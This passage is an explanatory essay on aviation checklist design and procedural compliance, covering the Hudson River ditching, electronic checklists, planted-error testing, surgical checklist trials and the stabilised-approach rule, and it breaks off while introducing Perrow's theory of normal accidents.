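On 15 January 2009 an Airbus A320 took off from New York's LaGuardia Airport with 155 people on board. About two minutes later, below 3,000 feet, it hit a flock of Canada geese and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain landed it on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and everyone survived.

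In less than half a minute, the captain switched on the engine ignition, started the auxiliary power unit (a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity), took over the controls from the first officer and asked for the checklist for losing both engines. The first officer had recently finished his training on the A320, so he was likely to find the list quickly. The captain flew, spoke to air traffic controllers and chose where to land.

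The manufacturer had written the checklist for a failure at cruise altitude, above 20,000 feet, where a crew has time to try restarting the engines. The first officer completed most of the first of its three parts, which together ran to three pages, and never reached the other two. An early step gave 300 knots as the best speed for a restart, and the pilots agreed they were flying slower than that. The birds had damaged the engines too badly to restart, but nothing in the cockpit showed this, so the first officer spent some of the available time trying.

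The crew also never reached the checklist step for starting the auxiliary power unit, but the captain had already started it. The NTSB concluded that starting it early improved the outcome by securing the electrical supply and keeping the flight computers in a mode that helps prevent a stall. The crew didn't reach the step for the button that closes openings below the waterline either, but this probably made little difference because the impact tore much larger holes in the fuselage.

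The accident shows that a crew needs to know which steps cannot wait, particularly when the checklist does not fit the situation. The NTSB thought the pilots would have been more likely to finish a checklist written for low altitude. But the accident does not show that captains should act ahead of the checklist. If the captain had switched off something he needed, investigators would probably have criticised him for not following it.

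Even in this crew, the captain had difficulty holding his intended speed on the final approach, which the NTSB attributed partly to workload and stress.

Investigators also tested whether he could have returned to an airport. In the simulator, pilots who knew the bird strike was coming and turned back immediately after it sometimes reached a runway. When the investigators added a 35-second delay for recognising the problem and deciding what to do, the attempt to return ended in a crash.

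### Practising the unexpected

US Airways had trained its pilots for the loss of both engines at high altitude, so the crew had to adapt what it had practised. Casner, Geven and Williams used a Boeing 747 simulator to test how well pilots adapt their training (*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?*, 2015). They gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies from their regular training, each in its familiar form and in a less predictable one. The pilots handled the familiar versions well and in similar ways, but their responses to the less predictable versions were less appropriate and varied widely.

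This experiment is better evidence than the 107 incident reports, because the same pilots faced the same kinds of emergency and the researchers changed how predictable the emergencies were. It suggests that pilots need to practise recognising an emergency as well as responding to it. Burian and colleagues add that checklists nearly always work in the simulator, and that instructors often reset it before the crew has dealt with the consequences. Crews therefore get little practice in deciding what to do when a checklist fails.

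Airlines could also train pilots to cope with stress. In stress exposure training, people learn how stress is likely to affect them and how to manage it, then practise under pressure. McClernon and colleagues (2011) gave people with no flying experience brief advice on staying focused, then had them practise a manoeuvre in a simulator with one foot in cold water. They later flew it more precisely in a real aircraft than a control group that had practised without the advice or the cold water. But neither group had to diagnose a fault or follow a checklist, and Dismukes and colleagues knew of no test of this training with experienced pilots.

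## Designing a checklist and testing whether it works

The engine-failure checklist on flight 1549 suited an aircraft at cruising altitude but was too long for one flying low. Designers of normal checklists also have to decide what to include, how to word it and when crews should read it. For decades they had almost no research to guide them. During the investigation of the 1987 Detroit crash, the human factors researcher Earl Wiener testified that he knew of no studies on how to design a checklist. He and Asaf Degani then searched American and Western European databases and found no such studies.

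Degani and Wiener (1990) describe their own study in full in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*. They watched 42 crews on 72 flights at one US airline, interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines, and read accident and incident reports from three databases. The crews did not know what the observers were looking for, and the observers took no notes in the cockpit, so the crews had less reason to be on their best behaviour than Berman's crews did. However, the observers had to rely more on memory.

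Degani and Wiener did not try to estimate how often crews made each mistake. Their report ends with 16 guidelines, and their 1993 journal article, *Cockpit Checklists*, gives a revised set of 11. Both sets are reasoned advice based on their observations and earlier psychology. Nobody had tested the guidelines by giving crews different checklists and comparing the results. In 2010, Dismukes and Berman still found few studies of the assumptions behind checklist design.

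### Which items to include, and how many

Designers disagree even about whether the pilots' shoulder harnesses belong on a checklist. Some argue that a list meant to confirm the state of the aircraft should cover everything that affects it, including the harnesses. Others argue that pilots fasten their harnesses anyway, a forgotten harness is unlikely to cause an accident, and every extra line makes the list more tedious.

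Airlines have disagreed widely about how long a checklist should be, even for the same aircraft. Between engine start and takeoff, one airline's Boeing 757 crews had to check 50 items, while another's had to check 13. Boeing's policy was to list only steps whose omission would directly harm the flight, and to leave out anything the aircraft's alerting system already displayed. Airlines that wanted longer lists could cite the crashes at Detroit and Dallas, where the takeoff warnings had failed.

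Some items get onto a checklist for other reasons. At one airline, the "no smoking" sign came on automatically when the landing gear was lowered, which was the cabin crew's signal to prepare for landing. After two 757s landed with flight attendants still standing, a government inspector required the airline to have pilots operate the sign by hand and to add it to the landing checklist. This gave the pilots another task at one of the busiest points of the flight. Degani and Wiener warn that a checklist can become a "dumping site" for problems that managers want to show they have solved. Lawyers add to the pressure to include items, since an airline would find it hard to defend a missing item after an accident.

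On one older jet, the lists from engine start to takeoff had 81 items. A pilot making five short flights would go through 405 of these items in a day. Pilots at that airline were worried about poor checklist discipline. Long-haul pilots, who ran their lists once or twice a day, objected less to long ones. Crews with long lists also tended to set the items as they read them, skipping the separate flow.

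Crews may be tempted to memorise a very short checklist instead of reading it. Of six 757 crews that Degani watched, two left the card in its slot for most of one flight, and their airline's list was very short. These were also short flights at the end of the day, with the captain monitoring, so the length of the list may not have been the main reason, and six crews are too few to tell.

If a long list is unavoidable, Degani and Wiener recommend dividing it into smaller lists, or grouping the items by system and leaving space between the groups. This helps pilots keep their place, though they still have just as much to check.

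### What the pilot has to say

Degani and Wiener advise replying with the item's state or value instead of "checked" or "set". They quote a pilot whose crew had left the speed markers on their instruments at the previous flight's landing speeds. When the crew reached the airspeed item on the checklist before takeoff, the markers looked normal and he replied "checked and set". He noticed the mistake during the takeoff roll. Reading out the speeds would have taken no longer and might have revealed the mistake.

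A specific reply still fails if the pilot recites it without looking. On the Delta flight that crashed at Dallas, the flaps were up, but the reply to "flaps" was "fifteen, fifteen, green light", for the handle, the gauge and the indicator light. The reply came less than a second after the challenge, too soon for the pilot to have checked all three properly. Specific wording probably helps most when the right answer changes from flight to flight, as the altimeter setting does, because the pilot has to look it up and can't answer from habit.

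Dismukes and Berman describe a checklist item whose wording was too vague. One airline's After Takeoff checklist had the challenge "Pressurization" and the reply "Checked". Under the airline's manual, the pilot was supposed to check four switches before answering. These switches controlled the "bleeds", which take air from the engines, and the "packs", which condition it for the cabin. The pilot also had to read the cabin altitude and the pressure difference between the inside and outside of the aircraft. The airline revised the item during the study, and Dismukes and Berman suggested further changes.

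| Version | Challenge | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Pressurization | Checked |
| Airline's revision | Bleeds and Packs | On and Auto |
| Suggested alternative, first item | Bleeds and Packs | Bleeds On, Packs Auto |
| Suggested alternative, second item | Pressurization | Auto or Standby, or the pressure difference, such as "Differential 2.0" |

The airline's revision lists the switches the pilot should look at but no longer includes the gauges. Boeing's revised list for the Helios aircraft similarly omitted the mode selector. The suggested alternative adds a second item to cover what was missing.

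One possible reply to that second item, "auto", directs the pilot to the selector, which was the switch that mattered on flight 522. But "auto" is nearly always the right answer, so it is easy to say without looking. The other reply, the pressure difference, changes as the aircraft climbs, so the pilot has to read the gauge. It also shows whether the cabin is holding pressure, whichever switch is wrong. But the number is useful only to a pilot who knows roughly what it should be at that point in the climb.

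Dismukes and Berman acknowledge that a longer list gives crews more chances to miss something. Suppose the extra line cuts the share of pressurisation errors that crews miss from 10 to 5 per cent, but makes them slightly worse at checking everything else. If all errors are equally common and equally serious, the line is worthwhile as long as the extra misses on the other items add up to less than 5 percentage points. On a four-item list, crews could become 1.6 points worse at each of the other three items and the line would still be worthwhile. On a 76-item list, a loss of 0.07 points on each of the other 75 would cancel the benefit. The same line may therefore be worth adding to a short list but not to a long one, though nobody has measured how much it worsens checking of the other items.

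### Where the list falls in the flight

A captain usually calls for a checklist when things are quiet, and the chance of an interruption grows with each item, so Degani and Wiener recommend putting the most critical items first. On Spanair flight 5022, an interruption caused the crew to miss the flaps, the last item on the After Start checklist. If the flaps had come first, the crew would have missed a different item.

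But a critical item can also come too early. On about three quarters of one airline's departures from Denver, crews reached the fuel item on the preflight checklist before the aircraft had been fuelled, according to an estimate in an incident report. On one flight, the crew deferred the item, continued with the rest of the list and took off. About ten minutes later, the second officer noticed that nobody had fuelled the aircraft, and they returned to Denver. Degani and Wiener also advise matching the order of the list to the work going on around the aircraft. They recognise that this can conflict with putting critical items first, but think critical items should usually have priority.

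They also recommend finishing the Taxi checklist as close to the gate as possible, so that the crew is not reading it near a runway. But the runway or the aircraft's calculated weight may change during the taxi, which can require a new flap or trim setting. They accept a second check on a later list for the few items whose omission could by itself cause an accident. If designers repeat many items, pilots may take each check less seriously because they expect another.

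A checklist that follows the cockpit layout helps pilots keep their place, and on a paper card only the order of the items shows where they are. But a fixed order may also make people check less carefully. Barshi and Healy (1993) asked people to proofread sets of multiplication problems, as a simple stand-in for a checklist. According to the abstract in Feldman, Barshi and colleagues (2017), *Designing Flightdeck Procedures*, people found significantly more planted errors when the order of the problems varied from set to set than when it stayed the same. Alerts that interrupted the routine also helped.

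Shuffling a paper checklist on the basis of this experiment would be risky, because pilots would lose the link between the list and the panels and might skip items. An electronic list that keeps the pilot's place would make a varied order more practical, but a trial would have to show that the extra attention was worth the extra searching.

### Who reads it

On aircraft with three crew members, the flight engineer sat behind the pilots with a good view of the panels and usually read much of the list. When manufacturers removed that seat, some airlines let the pilot monitoring both read and answer certain lists. This leaves the other pilot free to fly, but that pilot no longer checks the answers.

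In 1983, both engines stopped on a Republic Airlines MD-82 at 35,000 feet. The wing tanks were empty, although the centre tank held plenty of fuel. The first officer, who was new to the aircraft, had run the Climb checklist alone, as the airline required. He had planned to pause partway through, and then had to raise the flaps and change radio frequency. He later thought he had probably left the centre tank's pumps off when he resumed. The crew restarted the engines at 12,000 feet.

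Decisions made outside the cockpit can also take the second pilot away from a checklist. *On the Design of Flight-Deck Procedures* (Degani and Wiener, 1994) describes an airline whose marketing department wanted captains at the cockpit door to say goodbye to passengers, so the first officer had to do most of the shutdown checklist alone. A mistake on a parked aircraft is less dangerous than one in the climb, but the airline had changed a safety procedure for reasons unrelated to safety.

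### Electronic checklists

A paper card cannot show which items the crew has finished or remind them of one they put off. Airlines and air forces have tried several mechanical solutions. One major US airline used a panel on which pilots slid a cover over each completed item, or switched off a light beside it, so either pilot could see at a glance what remained.

*Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (Boorman, 2001) describes the electronic checklist that Boeing developed for the 777. A box marks the current line and moves on to the next incomplete item. The aircraft senses the position of many switches and levers, and the matching lines turn green only when the settings are right. The screen does not show "checklist complete" until every item is done. If the crew leaves a list and comes back, the list opens where they stopped.

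During an emergency, the system also queues the right checklist when the aircraft displays a fault message. If a step has to wait, the system adds it to the Approach or Landing checklist, so the crew does not have to remember it. It also collects notes about the fault's later effects, which the crew must review to complete the Approach checklist.

Boorman lists 15 kinds of error that crews make with paper checklists and judges that the 777's system prevents or reduces 14 of them. At Detroit, for example, the crew skipped the Taxi checklist and went on to the next one. The 777's system always displays the next list in sequence, so the first officer would have found the Taxi checklist on the screen, with the flaps item still incomplete. The remaining error is opening no checklist at all before takeoff or landing, as happened with the jet crew at Telluride. The system would not have helped them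 until they next opened it.

An aircraft cannot detect whether the pilots gave a proper briefing, and many older aircraft lack the sensors to confirm even switch positions. Pilots still have to check those items themselves, and they can see what they expect to see instead of what is there.

Boorman also tried to estimate how many accidents electronic lists would have prevented. He and a colleague reviewed several hundred accidents involving two-pilot jets since 1978, and studied 81 in detail. For each one they estimated the probability that the crew had made a checklist error, and the probability that an electronic list would then have prevented the accident. They multiplied the two, so if a checklist error was 60 per cent likely and the list had a 50 per cent chance of preventing the accident, that counted as 0.3 accidents prevented.

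| Type of list | Estimated accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| Keeps the crew's place but senses nothing | 8.3 |
| Also senses switches and links lists to fault messages, as on the 777 | 15.2 |
| Also warns if a takeoff or landing list is incomplete | 19.5 |

By this estimate, a system that only keeps the crew's place in the checklist gives more than half the benefit of the 777's system. Such a system would be useful for older aircraft because it needs no connection to their switches. But the probabilities were judgements by two Boeing employees who worked with the 777's system, and Boorman says they were not unbiased. The totals also leave out any accidents that electronic checklists might cause.

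Degani and Wiener cite two experiments by Rouse and colleagues that give some independent support. In both, people made fewer errors with a computer-based list than with a paper one. They were also faster in the first experiment, but slower in the second, which used a flight simulator and a list that sensed the state of the aircraft. Rouse and colleagues expected training or a better keyboard to fix the slowdown. Berman could add little from his own flights because only one of the 60 aircraft had an electronic checklist.

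### When the list checks itself

A pilot has less reason to look at a switch if the aircraft confirms that it is set correctly. In a NASA study, *Electronic checklists*, Degani and Palmer (1991) compared a paper checklist with two electronic versions that sensed the state of the aircraft. One electronic version required the crew to acknowledge every item, and the other marked items complete by itself. Twelve airline crews flew a routine trip of four short flights in a simulator. The researchers reported evidence of a "potential down-side" to a list that fully duplicates the crew's own monitoring.

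Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, studied a harder decision, whether to shut down an engine. They again compared the paper checklist with the two electronic ones, and also compared crews working from memory with crews working from a list. They concluded that crews gather less information when a procedure becomes more automatic, whether because they have memorised the steps or because they trust what the checklist shows about a system instead of looking at the system.

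Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported in a 1998 paper on automation bias that three quarters of the crews with the self-completing list shut down the wrong engine, compared with a quarter of those with a paper list. The groups were small, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. The crews were also making a diagnosis from conflicting evidence, which is a different task from confirming that the flaps are down.

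For a simple setting, the sensor may be a better second check than a pilot, because it has no expectations about where the switch should be. If the crew stops looking at a sensed item, little is lost unless the sensor fails. The larger risk is that crews also stop looking at items the aircraft cannot sense. Dismukes and Berman warn that pilots may come to rely on the electronic list and do the flow less carefully. Requiring an acknowledgement for each item should keep pilots more involved, but they can learn to press a button without looking, just as they learn to say "set" without looking.

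### Why nobody notices that checking has got worse

Pilots and airlines have little chance to learn whether any of these designs keeps people looking. Suppose a switch is wrong when the crew reaches the checklist on one flight in 1,000, and a pilot makes 500 flights a year. He gets one real test of his check every two years. Over ten years, a careful pilot who misses a tenth of these errors would miss one at most, and one whose checking has decayed until he misses half would miss two or three. Those misses might do no harm, or another safeguard might deal with them, so the second pilot could retire without learning that his checks were worse than other pilots'.

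His managers are unlikely to notice either. Degani and Wiener point out that managers generally learn about departures from procedure after an incident or accident.

Airlines send examiners to watch crews on ordinary flights, but Dismukes and Berman note that these examiners typically report fewer problems with checklists and monitoring than research observers do. Pilots have good reason to be careful when an examiner is deciding whether they are fit to fly, and examiners may pay more attention to other skills. Two airlines had replaced the traditional check with one that was modelled on the line safety audits and paid more attention to how crews check and monitor.

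Even a good observer cannot easily measure how many errors a crew would catch, because switches are rarely set wrong. To measure this, someone has to introduce errors deliberately.

### Planting errors

Dismukes and Berman suggest programming simulators with unexpected faults that a careful check should catch. An instructor could leave a selector in the wrong position before the crew arrives. Dismukes and Berman did not test the idea, but it would measure whether crews catch such faults, which an observer on a normal flight cannot do. It would also give feedback to pilots who missed the fault, since the instructor could show them that the selector they had just confirmed was in the wrong position.

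Measuring one person this way takes many trials. If a pilot catches 45 of 50 planted errors, his true detection rate could plausibly be from about 79 to 96 per cent. Few pilots would meet 50 planted errors in several years of simulator sessions. But 500 pilots who each met ten would give the airline 5,000 results, enough to compare two wordings of an item or to find the switch that crews most often overlook. Planted errors are therefore better suited to testing checklists than to grading individual pilots.

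Airport security uses the method during real work. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the software displays a message that it was a test, and if he misses it, a message that he missed it. Screeners therefore get the feedback that pilots lack, without anyone having to put a real weapon in a bag.

The results can also give a rough estimate of how many real items get through. If screeners catch 80 of 100 test images and find 12 real prohibited items in the same period, there were probably about 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 real items, of which they missed three. This assumes that real items are as easy to see as the test images. If screeners catch only half of the real items, there were about 24, and they missed 12. A designer who plants only obvious errors will get a high catch rate that doesn't measure how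 well people catch difficult ones.

Planting errors also changes how people check, because it makes targets more common. The experiments on rare targets suggest that this should make screeners more willing to report something suspicious. This helps as long as the tests continue and screeners cannot tell the test images from real ones. If the tests stop, detection will probably fall below the last measured rate. Pilots in a simulator already expect trouble, so an airline would get a more realistic result by planting errors only occasionally, in sessions devoted to something else.

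### What happened in operating theatres

Catching errors is meant to prevent harm, but in aviation harm is much harder to measure than errors caught, because accidents are rare. If one flight in a million crashed because of a missed checklist item, ten million flights would produce about ten such accidents, and chance alone could easily make that seven or thirteen. An effect on harm is easier to detect in surgery, because complications are common and hospitals introduced checklists recently enough to compare results before and after.

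Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization in eight hospitals, each in a different country. The surgical team stops to go through one part before the anaesthetic, another before the first incision, and the last before the patient leaves the theatre. The items include confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and giving antibiotics in time.

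The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the list and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and complications from 11 to 7 per cent. The share of operations in which teams carried out all six basic safety measures rose from 34 to 57 per cent, which makes it more plausible that the list had some effect. But the study had no comparison hospitals without the list, so it could not separate the list's effect from other improvements at the time. The hospitals had also joined a project to improve safety, and introduced the list with training and local leadership.

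A much larger test came when Ontario hospitals adopted surgical checklists under government pressure. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and complications fell from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant.

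This result rules out a benefit in Ontario as large as the one Haynes and colleagues found, but not a smaller one. The uncertainty range for deaths ran from a fall of about 20 per cent to a rise of about 3 per cent. If the observed difference was real, it amounted to roughly 60 fewer deaths in three months.

The gap between the studies has several plausible explanations. Ontario's death rate was already less than half the starting rate in the eight hospitals, so there may have been fewer deaths that a checklist could prevent. Three months may also have been too short for teams to change how they worked. Some of the improvement in the eight hospitals may have had other causes.

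Another possibility is that Ontario's teams completed the form without doing the checks. The nearly perfect compliance at hospitals there was self-reported. When Russ and colleagues (2015) watched operations in English hospitals, teams covered about two thirds of the items on average before the incision. At least one team member was missing in more than 40 per cent of cases, and in more than 70 per cent the team did not properly stop to concentrate on the list. Teams did not complete the final part of the list in 39 per cent of cases, largely because they were unsure when to do it. Degani and Wiener had seen similar problems in cockpits. These observations show that reported compliance can be misleading, but not whether it was in Ontario.

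The strongest evidence that the list itself helps comes from a randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals. Haugen and colleagues (2015) had surgical departments start using the list one after another in random order, so that they could compare departments with and without it under the same general trends. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, which could have been chance. The staff knew when they were using the list, and two hospitals cannot represent all others, but the design is considerably better than a simple before-and-after comparison.

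A later study in South Carolina suggests that the way hospitals introduce the checklist matters too. Haynes and colleagues (2017) followed 14 hospitals that completed a voluntary programme of training and support. The death rate among their patients within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38 per cent in 2010 to 2.84 per cent in 2013, while the rate at the state's other hospitals rose from 3.50 to 3.71 per cent. Hospitals that complete a voluntary programme may be better at improving in general, so the programme may not explain the whole difference.

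Surgeons have also tested emergency checklists in simulations. Arriaga and colleagues (2013), who included Boorman, put 17 operating-theatre teams through a total of 106 simulated crises, such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. Each team had checklists for a randomly chosen half of its crises. The teams missed 6 per cent of the critical steps with the checklists and 23 per cent without them. The researchers knew which steps each crisis required, so they could count the ones a team missed, but they could not tell from a simulation how many patients would have lived.

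## How far written procedures can protect a complex system

Researchers measured serious harm in surgical patients, but it is too rare in airline flying to measure on 60 flights. Dismukes and Berman instead looked at what happened to the aircraft after each deviation from procedure. Of the 518 deviations they traced, 89 per cent had no visible effect except to weaken a safeguard. Another 44 (9 per cent) led to an undesired aircraft state, a condition that reduces the safety margin until the crew corrects it, and 2 per cent led to further errors.

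The most common undesired states were wrongly set systems, wrong speeds and unstabilised approaches. There were also three cases of fuel below the reserve and one of too little clearance from terrain. Checklist and monitoring deviations made up about two thirds of all deviations in the study but only 15 of the 44 that led to these states, as one would expect, since a skipped check matters only when there is something wrong to find. The other 29 were mistakes in flying the aircraft, setting it up or planning.

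Layered defences seem to work well. Airlines had one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025 (IATA, 2026). If crews everywhere averaged 15 deviations per flight, as Berman's did, there would be about 84 million deviations for each fatal accident. The comparison is crude, since many accidents have other causes, but it shows how little pilots can learn about danger from their own flights. A pilot might skip a check throughout his career without harm and conclude that it was unnecessary, when other safeguards were protecting him.

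### The stabilised-approach rule

Looking at a switch takes a second, so few people would argue against doing it. The stabilised-approach rule is harder to defend to a busy crew, because it requires them to give up a landing that would probably have been safe.

Two of the airlines in Berman's study required crews to go around if the aircraft was not stabilised by 1,000 feet. The third introduced three checkpoints, or gates, during the study, at 1,500, 1,000 and 500 feet. A crew that missed either of the first two could correct the problem and continue, but a crew still unstable at 500 feet had to go around.

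Berman's crews flew 11 unstabilised approaches. They continued eight of them past the final gate, and the aircraft became stable at heights between 200 and 900 feet, five of them by 500 feet. The one that became stable at 200 feet touched down too far along the runway. Of the other three approaches, two became stable before the final gate and one ended in a go-around. Controllers had caused the original problem on three of the 11 approaches by leaving the aircraft too high and too fast.

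Industry figures show the same reluctance to go around. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports that 3.5 to 4 per cent of approaches are unstable and that crews continue to a landing in 95 to 97 per cent of these. AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) repeats that range from historical FAA data rather than a new count. The 2017 figures imply that one or two go-arounds per thousand approaches follow an unstable approach. This is consistent with Figuet (2023), who found between 1.5 and 6 per thousand, for all reasons, at large European airports. If every crew obeyed the rule to go around from an unstable approach, there would be 35 to 40 per thousand.

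A couple of airlines told Blajev and Curtis that their crews abandoned the landing nearly every time the rule required it. High compliance therefore seems possible, although the airlines said this off the record.

The rates also depend on what counts as unstable. Most airlines require a go-around if a single measure, such as speed, is outside its limits. The FAA's data programme counts an approach as unstable only if at least three are. Data4Safety's *Guidance for Identifying Unstable Approach with Flight Data* (2022), from a European programme that tested its method on about 1.4 million flights, generally requires three above 500 feet and one below. By that method, an aircraft 25 knots above its reference landing speed, with nothing else wrong, counts as unstable at 400 feet but not at 900. Crews may therefore break their own airline's rule on many approaches that these programmes don't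 count as unstable.

### Strict rules and judgement

Dismukes and Berman give two main reasons for taking the rule seriously. A pilot who is trying to rescue an approach may be too busy to judge whether he will succeed, and his confidence may come from landing fast on long runways, where it did no harm. With a fixed limit, the crew decides before the pressure starts, and the first officer has an objective reason to challenge the captain.

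The British regulator, the UK CAA, takes a similar view in its August safety notice, *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026). It reports that such landings have increased and that continuing an unstable approach makes a later adverse event 80 to 100 times more likely. Most of these events are hard landings, long landings or tail strikes. A captain may still continue if a specific hazard, such as an aircraft fault, makes going around more dangerous. A tight schedule, busy airspace or unease about flying the go-around does not justify continuing.

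Accident figures imply a smaller increase in risk. Suppose a share u of landings follow an unstable approach, and a share s of accidents do. An unstable approach then multiplies the risk by

[s ÷ (1 − s)] ÷ [u ÷ (1 − u)]

IATA's *Examining Unstable Approaches* (2022) lists an unstable approach as a factor in 26 per cent of approach and landing accidents between 2016 and 2020. If 4 per cent of landings follow an unstable approach, the risk is about eight times higher than after a stable one. With an older Flight Safety Foundation figure of 66 per cent, it would be about 47 times higher. These sources count different outcomes and may define "unstable" differently. Bad weather can also cause both an unstable approach and a bad landing, so the approach itself may not account for the whole increase, but even an eightfold increase is a good reason for a rule.

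The case for judgement is that these averages combine very different approaches. Dismukes and Berman describe an aircraft that reaches the gate with the right speed, path and configuration, but with its engines still at low power. The pilot monitoring can see that his colleague is about to advance the throttles. Going around would probably gain little, and it has risks. Pilots told Blajev and Curtis that one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits. At that rate, 1,000 extra go-arounds would produce about 100 such outcomes. Whether they would be worthwhile depends on how many of the 1,000 landings would have gone wrong, and how badly. Better training might also make go-arounds safer. The UK CAA wants crews to practise them from the awkward positions in which they need them.

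Blajev and Curtis's project surveyed 2,340 pilots, who generally did not consider their airlines' criteria realistic. Their memories of particular flights give less support to letting them decide whether to go around. The researchers randomly asked pilots who had both gone around and continued an unstable approach in the past five years to describe one or the other. Those who described continuing rated the approach as less risky than those who described going around (2.4 compared with 4.2 on a six-point scale). Yet the pilots who described continuing agreed much more strongly that they should not have made the decision they did (4.2 compared with 1.4).

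The random assignment determined which event the pilots described, not what they had done at the time. The ratings therefore cannot show that crews continued because they underestimated the risk. A safe landing may also have made the approach seem less risky afterwards. But many of these pilots did not defend their decision as good judgement.

### Rules that managers expect crews to bend

Dismukes and Berman leave open whether crews should have some latitude. They object more strongly to airlines that formally require exact compliance but expect crews to bend the rule to save time and fuel. Pilots who see this may conclude that other procedures are optional too. They advise airlines either to enforce the rule and explain why there are no exceptions, or to say openly how much deviation they will accept.

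The airline with three gates wrote some latitude into its procedures, but procedures can allow too much. The UK CAA warns that a lower gate for approaches in clear weather may lead to more rushed approaches and leave less time for a go-around.

An airline that wants strict compliance has to check whether its crews are complying. Blajev and Curtis recommend that managers set a target for compliance and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. They also recommend automatic alerts, which they think could be the most effective single measure. Beller, Bjurling and colleagues (2025) tested a digital assistant for approaches with several airline pilots in a simulator and reported that it improved go-around compliance. That is encouraging, but the result may not hold on real flights, where pilots have passengers with connections to catch.

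Repeated success can lead people to gradually accept something they would once have treated as a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Hot gas had damaged seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on several flights, although the design was not supposed to allow this. The shuttle kept returning safely, and engineers came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. In January 1986 a seal failed after a cold night, and the shuttle Challenger broke up, killing all seven people on board.

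In Vaughan's account, the engineers had largely followed NASA's formal process for accepting risks. Following it more closely would not have been enough to prevent the accident, because the damage had been approved under that process. Airlines could make the same mistake if they relaxed the approach rule just because most unstable approaches end safely.

### Two views of departures from procedure

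When nearly everyone breaks a rule, they may have become careless, or the rule may not suit the work. Sidney Dekker's safety paper *Failure to Adapt or Adaptations That Fail* (2003) describes two views that match these explanations. On the first, which could be called the compliance view, the written procedure is the safest known way to do a job, and following it more closely improves safety. On the second, the adaptation view, a procedure is a resource, and people need skill to apply it and to recognise when it does not fit. On this view, managers should find out why practice differs from the manual before trying to change what people do. Hale and Borys (2013) found the same division in a review of research on workplace safety rules.

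Some of the best evidence for the compliance view comes from the randomised trial of checklists in simulated operating-theatre crises, in which teams missed far fewer critical steps when they had the list. But the trial used only crises for which the researchers had a suitable checklist. The crew of US Airways flight 1549 had no checklist suited to their emergency, and the captain helped by starting the auxiliary power unit earlier than the available checklist called for. Counting every departure from a checklist as a failure would mean counting this helpful action as one.

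The adaptation view explains why departures from procedure cluster in particular places, such as the In-range checklist, which crews in Berman's study mostly ran as read-do. Crews at one airline also had to pause the Approach checklist until it was time to tell the flight attendants to sit down. The pause made the last part easy to forget, and the airline revised the checklist during the study.

*Exploring unstable approaches in aviation utilising functional resonance analysis method* examined 195 safety reports from one airline and similarly treated unstable approaches as a product of variation in everyday work. It found most of the variation in four tasks: controlling speed, configuring the aircraft, talking to controllers and managing the flight path. This helps an airline see which tasks to examine. But the reports describe near misses, so they cannot show how much the same tasks vary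 on approaches that go well.

A serious objection to the adaptation view is that people often adapt without knowing what they are giving up. A pilot who skips a flow can see the time he saves, but not the faults he would have found. Dekker recognises this problem, which is why his title also mentions adaptations that fail. Another difficulty is that some of Berman's crews seemed consistently less strict than others, and poorly designed procedures cannot easily explain all of that difference.

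Flight data could help show which view better fits the 1,000-foot gate. An airline could compare landings that were stable at 1,000 feet with those that became stable between 1,000 and 500 feet, on the same runways and in similar weather. If hard and long landings were equally common in both groups, the 1,000-foot gate would be preventing few bad landings. If they were more common among the landings that became stable later, crews would be wrong to think that the height made no difference.

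Hale and Borys suggest managing rules by drawing on both views. Workers help write the rules, supervisors talk with workers about where the rules do not fit, and the organisation revises the rules regularly. This would give crews a legitimate way to change a bad rule instead of quietly ignoring it. The scheme is plausible but unproven, and Hale and Borys offered it as something to test.

### When hazards combine

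Even good procedures cannot include a separate rule for every situation. Designers can write a rule for each hazard they know about, such as a tailwind, a late runway change or a failed sensor. But hazards can occur together, and the right response to one may make another worse. The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of hazards.

| Known hazards | Possible pairs | Possible trios | All combinations of two or more |
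|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,555 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 | About 1.1 quadrillion |

The table leaves out the order in which hazards occur, which may also matter. Most combinations will never happen or will cause no special difficulty, but designers cannot examine them all to find the dangerous ones.

Experience does not solve the problem either. Suppose there are 20 hazards, each present on one flight in 100 and independent of the others. An airline with 1,000 flights a day would have about one flight a day with exactly three hazards, but any particular set of three would occur without other hazards only about once every three years. Its crews would therefore have almost no experience of any particular combination.

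Dismukes and Berman found that most of the accidents in their earlier study came from several threats and errors that happened to coincide and made each other harder to manage. They recommend training pilots to recognise when threats are accumulating and to back out of the situation.

A rule can help with combinations of problems that nobody foresaw if it responds to the state of the aircraft, whatever caused it. The stabilised-approach rule does not require anyone to foresee a tailwind combined with a late clearance and a faulty altimeter. If the aircraft is too fast at a set height, the crew abandons the landing and goes around. This is a strong argument for having such a rule, even if the exact height is open to dispute. But the rule works only when there is a safe way out, and a crew with a fire on board or no working engines cannot simply go around and try again.

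### Perrow's argument and the reply

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will occasionally have accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are interactively complex, meaning their parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot readily understand. They are also tightly coupled, so one event quickly leads to another, leaving little time to intervene.

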